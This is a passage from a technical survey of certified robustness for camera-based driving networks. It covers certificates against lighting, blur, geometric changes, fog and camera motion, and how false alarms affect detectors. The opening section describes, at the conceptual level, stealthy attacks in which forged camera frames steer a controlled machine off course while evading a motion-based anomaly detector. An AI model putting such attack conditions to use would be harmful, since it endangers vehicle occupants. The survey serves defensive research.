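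The theorems require that the machine's deviation grow if uncorrected and that the controller return the machine to its path quickly. Faster correction makes the false measurements settle down sooner, so a better controller can make the attack harder to detect. For nonlinear machines, the equations of motion and the controller also must not curve too sharply, and the guarantee holds only with the probability that the noise and normal deviations stay within set limits.

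The attacker needs a good deal of access and knowledge:

- They must replace the camera images and may also have to falsify other sensors. Khazraei and colleagues expect this to happen electronically, through the camera's firmware, its driver software or its connection to the controller.
- They must know how the machine moves. They don't need to know the perception network or the noise levels.
- In one version of the attack, they also need a running estimate of the machine's true state. If it is exact and the initial offset is tiny, the attack can come arbitrarily close to undetectable.
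- In the other version, the equations of motion are enough, but the attack may become easier to detect as the intended deviation grows. For linear machines, the two versions are identical.

Khazraei and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps it upright. A network estimated the rod's angle from camera images, and a separate sensor measured its speed. Starting from an offset of 0.001 in angle and speed, the attacks drove the rod into the unsafe range, while the readings of the Kalman filter-based detector stayed at the same level as without an attack. Larger errors in the attacker's estimate of the state made the attack easier to detect, as the theory predicts.

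The paper also models a car, which drifts more slowly than a pendulum falls. The car travels at 25 metres per second and keeps its lane with a camera and a heading sensor. A hidden heading error of 0.1 degrees, well below the sensor's typical noise of about 0.6 degrees, moves the car sideways by about 4 centimetres a second, so it would take 34 seconds to drift 1.5 metres.

The theorem applies to any detector that receives the perception network's output and the sensor readings, but not the raw pixels. A detector that examines the image itself might notice a badly forged frame, though it couldn't catch a perfect forgery. Radar or satellite positioning data that the attacker doesn't control could also contradict the false images. The proof shows that suitable images exist, but not how to make them.

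Posters and stickers don't meet these conditions because nobody can adjust them from frame to frame. Khazraei and colleagues point out that most anomaly detectors can notice a patch designed only to cause maximum disruption. Motion checks are therefore still useful against cruder attacks, but they are unreliable once an attacker controls the camera's data.

### The price of a false alarm

Zhang and colleagues suggest a safe stop as the fallback when the detector rejects an image, and they consider some false alarms acceptable. For a moving car, the published rates are far too high. Their vision transformer at ε = 0.1 has one of the lowest, wrongly rejecting up to 3.6% of clean images. If the car checks every frame at 30 frames a second, that is up to about 65 false alarms a minute. The discriminator in AEGIS, which wrongly rejects 3.8% of clean images, would produce about 68. Limiting false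 alarms to one in ten hours of driving would require a rate of about one in a million images.

Nearly all alarms would also be false, because attacks are rare. If one image in a million is an attack and the detector catches every one, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% means about 36,000 false alarms for each real attack.

A worn or badly lit sign that has a small margin in one frame will probably have a small margin in the next, so false alarms come in runs. Waiting for several alarms in a row therefore helps less than one might expect. False alarms may also be more common in rain, in fog and at night, when an unexpected stop is especially dangerous.

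Adversarial training reduces false alarms by enlarging the margins on clean images. For VGG16 at ε = 0.5, it cut the false-alarm rate of the detector's second version from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. Even at that rate, the detector would reject about ten clean frames a second.

Shumailov and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2020. Their detector certifies that clean images don't trigger alarms, but it lets some attacks through. This suits a car that stops at every alarm, though the car has no guarantee against the attacks the detector misses.

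A gentler fallback would make each false alarm less disruptive. The car could slow down, ignore the doubtful sign and rely on a map or another sensor until it gets a clearer view. This only helps if the detector raises an alarm, and a smooth perturbation that produces a stable wrong label may never trigger one.

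## Can blur, light and camera motion be certified directly?

Shadows, haze and changes of exposure are often large when measured pixel by pixel, but a few numbers can describe many of them. An even darkening needs only one, the number of levels that every pixel loses. A certificate can cover a range of that number instead of a ball of pixel changes:

for all α between −a and a: f(φ(x, α)) = f(x).

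Here φ is the transformation, such as a change of brightness, and α is its parameter. All the darker and brighter versions of one photograph lie on a line in the space of images. Certifying against φ directly only requires the classifier to be stable along this line. This is much easier than being stable over a whole ball that reaches the ends of the line, which no useful classifier can be.

### Brightness as one extra input

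In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) use an ordinary verifier to address this question for an Airbus prototype that classifies objects on a runway. The method would also work for traffic signs. They add a layer in front of the network that computes every pixel value as xᵢ + b, where xᵢ is fixed at the pixel's value in the photograph and b is a new input that can take any value from −β to β.

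For a uniform shift of up to 10 levels out of 255, which was far too large for pixel smoothing in the earlier example, β is 0.039. The verifier now searches the range of only one number, and the encoding is exact.

Having b as the only input also limits the number of cases to check. As b moves across its range, each neuron in the network's first layer switches on or off at most once, so a thousand neurons divide the range into at most 1,001 pieces. If pixels changed independently, those neurons could produce up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. Deeper layers divide the range further, but b is still the only variable to search.

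Contrast works similarly, with xᵢ replaced by μ + c(xᵢ − μ), where μ is a fixed mean brightness and c is the contrast factor. Elboher and colleagues have to build a separate network for each photograph because c multiplies the pixel values and verifiers usually handle only linear operations. Brightness doesn't have this restriction, so they can also let every xᵢ vary a little and certify brightness and noise together.

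Their network has about 8,000 neurons, takes greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels and classifies 85.3% of test images correctly. For each image they wanted results for 30 combinations of noise and brightness. A proof for one combination also covers all smaller ones, and a counterexample rules out all larger ones, so they needed only about 12 verifier runs per image. Even so, the analysis of 48 of the 1,145 images did not finish within the limit of 80 hours per image.

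Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network is considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Some of this follows from the definitions, because noise of up to 0.1 per pixel includes a uniform brightness shift of 0.1. Any network that is stable against the noise is therefore also stable against the shift, and only the size of the gap is informative about this network.

### Noise on the parameter

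Randomized smoothing can also work on the parameter, and it can handle larger networks than a verifier can. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) does this for transformations described as resolvable, meaning that applying two in a row is equivalent to applying one of the same kind. For example, brightening by 10 levels and then by 5 is the same as brightening by 15. Two Gaussian blurs are likewise equivalent to a single Gaussian blur whose squared radius is the sum of their squared radii.

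To certify a stop sign against changes in brightness, TSS makes 100,000 copies of the image, shifts the brightness of each copy by a random amount and counts the votes for "stop". If an attacker has already darkened the sign by α, the random shifts come on top of that. The network then sees the same kind of copies, but with shifts centred on −α instead of zero. This is the smoothing argument again with one dimension in place of thousands, so the label holds as long as

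|α| < σΦ⁻¹(pA),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the random brightness shift.

With σ = 0.3, certifying a shift of 10 levels requires only that "stop" provably wins more than 55.2% of the votes. If it wins 99%, the certificate covers shifts of up to 0.70, or 178 levels. These limits don't depend on the size of the image. The base network must classify randomly brightened and darkened signs correctly, so Li and colleagues train it on such images.

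The best noise depends on the transformation. A blur can't be negative, so random blurs can follow an exponential distribution, which has only positive values. If its mean is m, the certificate covers additional blur of up to

m · ln(1 / (2(1 − pA))).

For pA = 0.99, this is 3.9 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for Gaussian noise.

The number of copies limits the range that can be certified, as it does for pixel noise. Li and colleagues tried to certify ImageNet photographs against shifts of up to 100 pixels. With random shifts of σ = 20 pixels, they certified none, because even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies only about 3.8σ, or 76 pixels. With σ = 30 pixels, the limit rises to about 114 pixels, and the certified accuracy was 50.0%.

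### Rotation and scaling

Rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees doesn't give quite the same picture as rotating it once by 30 degrees. After each rotation the new pixels fall between the old ones, and the program has to interpolate, which blurs the picture slightly. The argument used for brightness therefore fails for rotation and scaling.

Li and colleagues instead cover the range of angles with a chain of small ℓ2 balls:

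1. Rotate the image to each of N evenly spaced angles.
2. Add ordinary pixel noise to each rotated image and compute its certified radius. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
3. Bound M, the largest ℓ2 distance between the image at any angle in the range and the nearest of the N rotated images.
4. Certify the whole range if all N images get the original label and M is less than R.

The third step has to account for infinitely many angles. The program measures the distance at a finer set of angles, then uses a Lipschitz constant for rotation to bound how much the distance can grow between them. On CIFAR-10, one setting uses 556 angles for the classifier and 200 finer positions in each gap, where the program only compares images and doesn't run the classifier. To avoid sudden jumps at the edges, the method blacks out everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image, which removes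 about 21% of a square image.

The table gives certified accuracy on 500 test images from each dataset. The last column gives the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet network when an attacker chose the worst parameter it could find. That network's accuracy on the untouched images was 74.4%.

| Change | CIFAR-10, certified | ImageNet, certified | ImageNet, undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
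| Brightness | 87.0% (±40%) | 70.0% (±40%) | 18.4% |
| Contrast and brightness | 82.4% (±40% each) | 61.4% (±40% each) | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur | 63.6% (squared radius up to 16) | 51.6% (up to 36) | 8.2% |
| Shift of the picture | 80.8% (up to 20 pixels) | 50.0% (up to 100 pixels) | 46.2% |
| Rotation | 63.6% (±30°) | 30.4% (±30°) | 37.0% |
| Scaling | 58.8% (±30%) | 26.4% (±30%) | 49.8% |

The result for brightness is the strongest. A uniform shift of 40% has an ℓ2 norm of 155 in an ImageNet picture, about 80 times the 1.9 that certification with pixel noise could reach, and certifying against it lowers accuracy by only a few points.

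The certificates for rotation and scaling are less convincing because they still depend on pixel noise. The noise lowers accuracy on untouched images to 46.2% for the rotation model and 50.8% for the scaling model. Under attack, the rotation model's accuracy is 37.8%, hardly more than the undefended network's, and the scaling model's is 36.4%, 13 points below the undefended network's. The proofs are valid, but a carmaker using these models would have to accept more misread signs. Certifying one ImageNet picture also takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds.

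### Changes without a formula

Defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation don't combine as neatly as Gaussian blur. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a surrogate, a neural network that takes an image x and a parameter θ and imitates the transformation. It has the form

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

F₁ encodes the parameter, F₂ encodes the image, and H turns the sum back into a picture. The method then adds two kinds of noise, one to the parameter with standard deviation σ₁, and one to the sum inside the surrogate with standard deviation σ₂. The second noise makes up for the part of the transformation that isn't resolvable. The certified range of the parameter is

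R = (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / (2M), with M = √(1/σ₁² + d²/σ₂²).

Here d measures how far the surrogate is from being resolvable, in the worst case over the range. If d is zero, the formula is the usual one for noise on a parameter. With σ₁ = 0.25 and σ₂ = 0.1, increasing d from 0 to 0.3 raises M from 4 to 5, so the range shrinks by a fifth.

This certificate applies to the surrogate, not to the real lens blur it approximates. If the surrogate's picture differs from the true one by less than ε in the ℓ2 norm, Hao and colleagues prove that the range for the true transformation is greater than R(1 − Aε), where A depends on how steeply the surrogate's layers react. The guarantee therefore depends on d, A and ε, which must all hold for every parameter value in the range, including untested ones. Measuring the surrogate's error on sample images gives a good estimate of ε but not a proof.

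On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy is 45.3% for pixelation, 44.6% for zoom blur, 39.7% for rotational blur and 25.0% for defocus blur. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it falls to between 13.1% and 30.2%. The bounds are fairly tight, since an adaptive attack using defocus blur left 25.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly classified, half a percentage point above the certified figure.

TSS tends to do better than GSmooth on transformations for which it has a specific bound. For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, TSS certifies 70.6%, compared with 65.6% for GSmooth. The GSmooth paper introduces its method with a picture of falling snow, but its main results cover blur, pixelation, brightness, contrast and geometric changes, not weather.

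### Several changes at once

A camera that drives out of a tunnel may change its exposure and its contrast together. TSS can smooth over both parameters, and the two then share one budget. For a contrast factor eᵏ and a brightness shift b, with noise levels σ and τ, the condition is

√((k/σ)² + (eᵏb/τ)²) < (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)) / 2,

where pA and pB include a correction for the change in contrast. If the contrast term uses 60% of the budget, 80% remains for the brightness term, because the squares add up.

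In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) offer a procedure for any combination of resolvable changes. They move the parameters along a path from the original image to the altered one. At each point they bound how fast the correct label can lose votes, then add up these bounds along the path. If the total loss can't bring the label down to half the votes, the label holds everywhere on the path. They compute the bounds from samples, so the certificates contain some numerical error, which they find is small with enough samples.

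The results on ImageNet depend heavily on which changes occur together:

| Changes | Ranges | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% |
| Contrast | factor 0.6 to 1.4 | 68% |
| Contrast, brightness | 0.6 to 1.4; ±0.4 | 62% |
| Brightness, shift | ±0.2; ±56 pixels | 46% |
| Contrast, shift | 0.8 to 1.2; ±25 pixels | 9% |
| Contrast, brightness, shift | 0.8 to 1.2; ±0.2; ±15 pixels | 6% |
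| Shift, blur, brightness, contrast | ±3 pixels; 1 to 3; ±0.1; 0.95 to 1.05 | 20% |

Korzh and colleagues attribute the very low figures to too much smoothing. When contrast and shifts are both randomized, the correct label often gets less than half the votes, and then the method can't certify anything.

Their table lists no competing result for the last row, but TSS had already reached 32.8% on ImageNet for the same four changes over wider ranges, with a squared blur radius up to 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, and contrast and brightness within 20%. TSS used 100,000 copies per image instead of 1,000, which may explain some of the difference. The 20% therefore reflects one method and its settings, and higher results are possible. Still, 32.8% is less than half the figure for brightness alone.

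### When the camera or the car ahead moves

Rotating a flat picture is a good model of a camera that rolls about its line of sight. Sideways motion is harder to model because near objects move further across the picture than distant ones. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera 10 centimetres to the side shifts an object at 10 metres by 10 pixels and one at 50 metres by 2 pixels. No single shift of the whole picture reproduces this, so certifying against sideways motion requires the depth of the scene.

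The chain of small balls can still work if a program can supply the view from each camera position. *Pixel-wise Smoothing for Certified Robustness against Camera Motion Perturbations* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this by dividing the range of camera motion into small cells and bounding how much the picture can change within each one. It adds noise to the pixels rather than the camera's position, so it doesn't have to project the scene from a new random position for every vote.

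In *COMMIT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) use a similar chain for detectors that combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. In the driving simulator CARLA, they placed a car in front of the automated vehicle and either turned it by up to 30 degrees each way or varied its distance from 10 to 15 metres. They tested each kind of motion in 62 scenarios, set at 15 places in one simulated town, with different car colours and with or without buildings and pedestrians.

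To certify the full range of rotation, they divide it into steps of 0.1 degrees. At each step they run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies, with separate noise for the image and for the lidar points. If Mx and Mp bound how much the image and the points change between steps, the two sensors together count as a shift of

√(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)

standard deviations. If the two ratios are 0.6 and 0.8, the shift is 1, and the certificate uses the 16th percentile of the noisy outputs in place of the median.

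The detection certificate holds if this lower percentile of the detector's confidence is at least 0.8 at every step. The overlap certificate uses the percentiles of the predicted box's position, size and direction to compute a lower bound on its 3D IoU with the true box, and this bound must be at least 0.5.

Unlike the rotation bound in TSS, the proof assumes that within each 0.1-degree step the input never changes by more than it does from one end of the step to the other. Huang and colleagues checked this by experiment, which doesn't establish it for every scene. The guarantees hold with 95% confidence, rather than the more usual 99.9%.

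| Detector | Sensors | Detection, turn of ±30° | Overlap, turn of ±30° | Detection, 10–15 m | Overlap, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract gives the gain over single sensors as at most 48.39%, but the gain on the overlap certificate is larger for rotation, at 53 percentage points for 30 degrees and 68 for 25 degrees. The 48.39% figure matches the overlap certificate for the full range of distances, where CLOCs certifies 48.39% of scenarios and the single-sensor detectors certify none. The 2025 conference version adds a third fusion detector, MVX-Net, and repeats the 48.39% figure.

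A second sensor doesn't always help, either. CLOCs has a lower certified detection rate than the camera alone when the car turns, and FocalsConv has a lower one when the distance changes. For turns of up to 20 degrees, the lidar detector certifies the overlap in all scenarios, compared with 69% for CLOCs. FocalsConv is certified to detect a turning car but not to locate it. A planner needs both guarantees in the same scene. For CLOCs at 30 degrees, the separate rates for each guarantee show only that between 3% and 50% of scenarios have both.

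Certifying changes in the car's rotation and distance together would take far more computation. The rotation has 600 steps and the distance 500, so a grid over both has 300,000 cells. With 1,000 noisy copies for each cell, one scenario would take 300 million runs of the detector. Huang and colleagues intend certification to happen before deployment, but a third or fourth parameter would make it impractical even then.

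### Uneven light and fog

A soft shadow darkens some parts of a sign more than others, so a certificate for uniform changes in brightness doesn't cover it. The method extends to uneven light if the shadow's shape is known. In the encoding of Elboher and colleagues, the weights from b to the pixels are all 1. Replacing them with the shadow's strength at each pixel leaves the shadow's overall darkness, a single number, as the only unknown.

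If the shape is unknown, one could describe it as a mixture of k fixed smooth patterns and smooth over the k amounts. Adding patterns is resolvable, so the theorem behind TSS applies. Suppose a haze has an ℓ2 norm of 17.6, as in the earlier example, and consists only of such patterns. With pA = 0.99, certifying it takes noise with σ = 7.6 on each amount. How much this disturbs the picture depends on k:

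| Patterns in a 224-by-224 colour image | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|
| 48 (the 16 smoothest waves in each colour) | 34 levels |
| 2,352 (the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction) | 241 levels |
| 150,528 (every possible change) | 1,926 levels |

A network could probably learn to read signs through smooth noise of 34 levels, but not through the noise in the other two rows. Large smooth changes may therefore be certifiable in principle, provided that very few patterns describe them. This is a calculation from the theorem, not an experimental result. The brightness tests by Li and colleagues and by Korzh and colleagues change the whole picture evenly.

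Fog of a fixed pattern F and unknown density t also fits the theory. Adding it to an image x gives (1 − t)x + tF, and two layers of the same fog make one denser layer. If the first hides 40% of the scene and the second 50%, they leave 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% visible, the same as a single layer with t = 0.7. Real fog fits less well, because its density in the picture depends on the distance to each object.

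Li and colleagues tested robustness to weather by experiment but did not certify it. They tested a model smoothed against blur, brightness, contrast and shifts, using ImageNet pictures with about 20 kinds of corruption at the highest severity, including fog, snow and frost. It classified 21.9% correctly, compared with 18.3% for an ordinary network and 25.7% for one trained with AugMix, which gives no certificates. Stability against the certified changes therefore carried over only slightly to other kinds of corruption.

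### Changes outside the declared family

A certificate around the image the car receives must also cover the clean image. This is possible after uniform darkening, because brightening reverses it. Blur has no such inverse, so a certificate around a blurred sign covers only further blurring, not the sharp original. Darkening causes the same problem if it turns part of the sign completely black, because brightening can't restore the lost detail. The published accuracies are for certificates around clean test images, where this problem doesn't arise.

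An attacker can also combine a change that the certificate covers with one that it doesn't. TSS can extend its certificate to include small additional ℓ2 changes. On ImageNet, certified accuracy for rotation within 30 degrees and brightness within 20% falls only from 26.8% to 26.6% when the attacker may also make any pixel change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.05. But that limit is equivalent to shifting every pixel by only one thirtieth of a level, and even SmoothFool's lightly smoothed perturbations for undefended ImageNet networks were on average at least seven times as large. Adding a perturbation of that size to an evenly darkened sign takes the image outside the certified set, even if the darkening alone was well inside it.

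## Can a learned image model define what is certified?

A neural network can learn changes that no simple formula describes. For example, it can learn how a street's appearance changes from noon to dusk by training on many pairs of photographs that show the same street at both times. The perturbation set then consists of every picture the trained network can produce within a limited range of its control values. GSmooth also trains a network, but only to imitate a transformation that a program can already compute.

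### Learning changes from pairs of images

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, define the perturbation set as

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖₂ ≤ ε }.

The generator g takes an image x and a list of control values z and returns an altered image. The limit ε applies to the control values, not to the pixels.

The generator is one part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which consists of three networks. They train together on pairs of images, x and an altered version x̃:

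1. The encoder takes both images and returns a range of likely control values for the change between them.
2. The prior network takes only x and returns a range of control values for changes in general.
3. The decoder, which is g, takes x and a z from the encoder's range and tries to reproduce x̃.

Training penalizes errors in the reproduced image and differences between the two ranges. The second penalty matters because x̃ is not available at certification time, so the control values have to come from the prior network's range. After rescaling, that range becomes a ball around zero.

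Wong and Kolter give two conditions for a good set. The "necessary subset" condition requires the set to contain a close approximation of x̃ for every real pair. Otherwise, a certificate would miss changes that really happen. The "sufficient likelihood" condition requires that random control values be likely to produce images like x̃, which makes the generator useful for creating training data. They prove that a CVAE with a low enough training loss meets both conditions. How closely it meets them depends on the loss, and they acknowledge that real networks may never reach a loss low enough to eliminate the error.

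To certify a classifier f, the method uses ordinary randomized smoothing but adds the noise to the generator's input z instead of the pixels. The majority vote over the noisy samples then certifies the generator and the classifier together, and the label holds for every z within a certified radius of the original.

### Half of which lighting changes?

For lighting, the task was to label every pixel with its material, such as fabric, plastic or paper. Wong and Kolter trained the generator on about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lightings. They then encoded the lighting changes in a separate set of scenes and measured the length of each z. Half of the changes had a length of 7.35 or less, and the whole set extended to a length of 17.

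With smoothing noise of σ = 6.90, the network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting. At radius 7.35, only 12.4% of pixels had a certified correct label. Wong and Kolter describe this result as certifying robustness to "50% of lighting perturbations" because half of the recorded lighting changes fit inside that radius. The certification does not cover lighting that differs from the dataset's, such as low sun on a wet road.

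The learned set contains something like the soft shadows that pixel norms don't capture. When Wong and Kolter searched it for the most harmful lighting at radius 17, the images began to show dark shadows across objects. A network trained under one fixed lighting classified 14.9% of pixels correctly in this test. Adversarial training on generated lighting raised accuracy to 35.4%, but the test does not certify robustness.

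They also trained a generator on CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, frost and snow. For half of the changes, z had a length of 3.9 or less, and the best smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 39.4% at that radius. At a radius of 10.2, which covers three quarters of the changes, its certified accuracy was zero. The kind of corruption largely determines the length of z. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow, so the 39.4% certified accuracy at 3.9 doesn't apply to those weather corruptions.

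This generator also starts from the clean image, which a car driving in fog doesn't have. The lighting generator avoids this problem because it was trained on random pairs of lightings, with none treated as the original.

### One direction for each kind of change

Smoothing in latent space gives a guarantee at a stated confidence. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) presents GCERT, a method that aims for a deterministic proof instead. It represents the original picture by a point z in a generator's latent space and a change, such as rain, by a direction v. The points on the straight line from z to z + av, where a is the maximum strength, then represent the picture with increasing amounts of rain.

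A verifier treats the generator and the driving network as one network and passes this line through it. If both use only piecewise-linear operations such as ReLU, the line comes out as a chain of straight pieces, which the verifier can compute exactly. For a fixed number of layers, the computation required grows polynomially with the network's width, but for a region of many dimensions it grows exponentially.

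The line is only useful if it contains the right pictures, so Yuan and colleagues impose two requirements:

- Independence means that moving along a direction changes only one property. GCERT measures how the picture responds to small changes in z, discards directions with almost no effect, and picks directions at right angles to each other from the rest.
- Continuity means that the picture changes gradually along the line. Without it, a line meant to cover rotations of up to 30 degrees might contain a picture rotated by 90 degrees. GCERT adds a training penalty whenever a picture partway along the line differs from a blend of the pictures at its two ends.

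Neither technique fully guarantees its requirement. Directions at right angles in latent space can still affect the same property of the picture, and the measured responses describe only small movements. A training penalty discourages sudden jumps but does not rule them out. Yuan and colleagues checked continuity for rotation, shifts, scaling and shearing on thousands of sampled pictures and found no violations, but they had no correct answer to compare with for rain and fog. Their proof that the line contains all the intended pictures and no others therefore assumes an ideal generator and may not hold for a real one.

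For driving, they trained a separate generator for each kind of weather on unpaired photographs, such as some taken in sunshine and others in rain. They then tested whether a steering network provably kept its decision on 500 dashcam images of 256 by 128 pixels. The verifier, AI², uses approximate bounds because images of this size are too large for exact analysis.

| Weather | Certified at strength 0.2 | At 0.5 | At 0.8 |
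|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 97.5% | 80.3% | 70.9% |
| Fog | 96.2% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

In the remaining cases, either the steering decision changed or the bounds were too loose to rule out a change. The strengths are generator settings, so a carmaker can't read 0.8 as a visibility in metres. Each generator produces one kind of weather, so the results don't cover rain and fog together.

### A decoder in front of the controller

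*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) verifies a range of driving scenes instead of changes to one image. Its method, SEVIN, trains a variational autoencoder to compress greyscale images of 80 by 64 pixels from the CARLA driving simulator into codes of eight numbers. It groups the images by steering command, for example those between 0.1 and 0.4, and for each group finds a convex shape in the latent space that encloses the group's codes. α,β-CROWN then passes the whole shape through the decoder and the controller and bounds the steering output.

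Parameshwaran and Wang tested two controllers, NvidiaNet and ResNet18, on five properties. Two required only the correct steering direction, and three required the output to stay within a narrower range. Both controllers satisfied all five on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. They then trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or added motion blur. With brightness changes of up to 20%, NvidiaNet failed the property for commands between 0.1 and 0.4. ResNet18 passed all five properties at changes of up to 40% but failed two at 50%. Their results table shows ResNet18 passing every blur test, although their text reports failures at the strongest blur.

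The proof covers the decoder's images, which only approximate what the camera records. To connect the two, Parameshwaran and Wang assume that the controller's output changes very little, ideally by about 1%, when the decoder's version replaces the original image. Limiting this change is sensible because it reflects the effect on steering, not just the difference in pixels. But checking the assumption on sample images doesn't prove it for every image.

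The proof also assumes that any code between two right-turn codes decodes to a picture of a right turn, but a decoder won't necessarily do this. One of the paper's formulas groups the pictures by the controller's own output instead of the recorded command, so a controller that consistently steered the wrong way could still pass.

### A line between two rendered frames

A simulator can supply both ends of a change without any training. In September 2026, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, used CARLA to render the view from the same camera position in clear conditions and in fog, at night or in low sun. They connected the two pictures with a straight line:

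x(s) = x_clear + s(x_cond − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The picture is clear at s = 0 and shows the condition at full strength at s = 1. Values in between blend these two pictures pixel by pixel. As with uniform brightness, the verifier has to handle only one unknown number per picture, s.

The experiments used a highway and an urban arterial road. Each road had one steering network trained only on clear conditions and another trained on clear, fog, night and low-sun conditions. The networks are small so that a verifier can handle them, with 5,152 and 15,456 ReLU neurons for the highway and 50,944 and 101,888 for the arterial road. They control only the steering, and the car drives at a constant 8.94 metres per second (20 mph).

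The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car can move 0.668 metres sideways before it leaves the lane. To turn this budget into a steering limit, Ghalan and colleagues use a simple model of the car's motion. A constant steering error Δ, lasting for T seconds at speed v in a car with wheelbase L, moves the car sideways by

y = v²T²Δ / (2L).

L is 3.005 metres. T is 1.85 seconds, based on the steering errors at which the car began to leave its lane on the highway. Setting y to 0.668 metres gives a steering tolerance of 0.0120 times the maximum steering angle of 70 degrees, or about 0.84 degrees.

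The verifier compares the steering output for the altered pictures with the output for the clear picture at positions along the whole route, 133 on the arterial road. At each position it divides the range of s into 16 parts, because narrower parts give tighter bounds. With four parts, one bound exceeded the tolerance by 7%. The verifier certifies a network if it proves that the average steering deviation over the route stays within the tolerance, even if s takes a different value at every position. Testing every combination of ten strengths at the 133 positions would take 10¹³³ laps, while computing the bound takes a few minutes on one graphics card.

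Each network also drove three laps in each condition at full strength. The table leaves out clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, trained on clear only | Stayed in lane, certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Highway, trained on all four | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified | Stayed in lane, certified |
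| Arterial, trained on clear only | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified | Left lane, not certified |
| Arterial, trained on all four | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, not certified | Stayed in lane, certified |

No certified network left its lane, and the bounds matched the driving in 10 of 12 cases. The highway results are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose T using highway drives. They kept the same T for the arterial road, where the bounds matched the driving in four of six cases. The certified arterial network used the entire lane budget in low sun.

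For both mismatches, Ghalan and colleagues found specific sequences of strengths along the road that push the average deviation to about 1.2 times the tolerance, so loose bounds don't explain them. CARLA applies one strength to the whole road, so no lap contained such a sequence. Real fog does come in banks, but it is unlikely to thicken and thin in exactly the most harmful pattern.

Each certificate also applies only to the individual network that was tested. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks on all four conditions for the arterial road, and none met a stricter limit in driving tests.

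### Failures between the captured conditions

The study's most interesting result is for the arterial network trained only on clear conditions. The table gives that network's average steering deviation as a multiple of the tolerance, with the strength held constant along the whole road.

| Condition | Deviation at full strength | Largest deviation | Strength s at the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
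| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 | 0.60 |

Checking only the captured pictures would have certified the network in both conditions. Checking the whole line reveals larger deviations in between, which is a good argument for certifying ranges instead of single conditions.

Ghalan and colleagues also say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane on every lap. That doesn't follow, because the laps were run at full strength, where the average deviation was well within the tolerance. The conditions in which the car failed would therefore have met the criterion.

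Averaging over the whole route may be the reason. If the steering deviates by four times the tolerance at 30 consecutive positions and not at all at the other 103, the average is 0.90 times the tolerance, so the network gets a certificate. Yet by the formula for y, such an error would move the car 2.7 metres sideways in 1.85 seconds. Ghalan and colleagues chose the average because a limit on the worst single frame rejected networks that drove well. An average over a few seconds at a time would fit their derivation better.

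The fog result is also very close to the limit. If T were about a hundredth of a second shorter, the largest deviation would fall within the tolerance. Ghalan and colleagues leave driving the car at the intermediate strengths to future work.

The method's proof covers every strength, but only for one frame in eight. At this speed those frames are about 14 metres apart, and the proof doesn't cover the views between them.

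### Is a blend the same as thinner fog?

Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog, the Koschmieder model. It mixes each pixel of the clear picture J with the colour of the fog A:

x = tJ + (1 − t)A, with t = e^(−βd).

Here d is the distance to the object, β the density of the fog, and t the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The formula reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in pixel values in the road area (R² = 0.848). But the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so Ghalan and colleagues rejected the formula. They could have learned little about the network's behaviour in the simulator from a proof about the formula's fog.

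The blends between two rendered frames could have a similar problem. Suppose the full fog lets through half the light from a lane marking 20 metres away. By the formula, it lets through 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the light from a marking 100 metres away. The table compares a blend at s = 0.5 with thinner fog that looks the same at 20 metres.

| Picture | Light from 20 m | Light from 100 m |
|---|---|---|
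| Full fog | 50% | 3% |
| Blend of clear and full fog, s = 0.5 | 75% | 52% |
| Thinner fog | 75% | 24% |

The blend leaves the distant marking more than twice as visible as real fog would. It looks more like a clear view through a partly fogged window, and no single fog density produces it. The failure at s = 0.41 may therefore not occur in fog of any density. Rendering several densities in CARLA and comparing the steering outputs would show whether it occurs in the simulator.

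As the sun sinks, the edge of a shadow moves across the road. A blend instead keeps the edge in place and gradually darkens the whole shadowed area, so a certificate for the line doesn't cover the shadow's intermediate positions. GCERT may have the same weakness, because its continuity penalty pulls the generator towards the same kind of blend.

### The part a generator cannot reproduce

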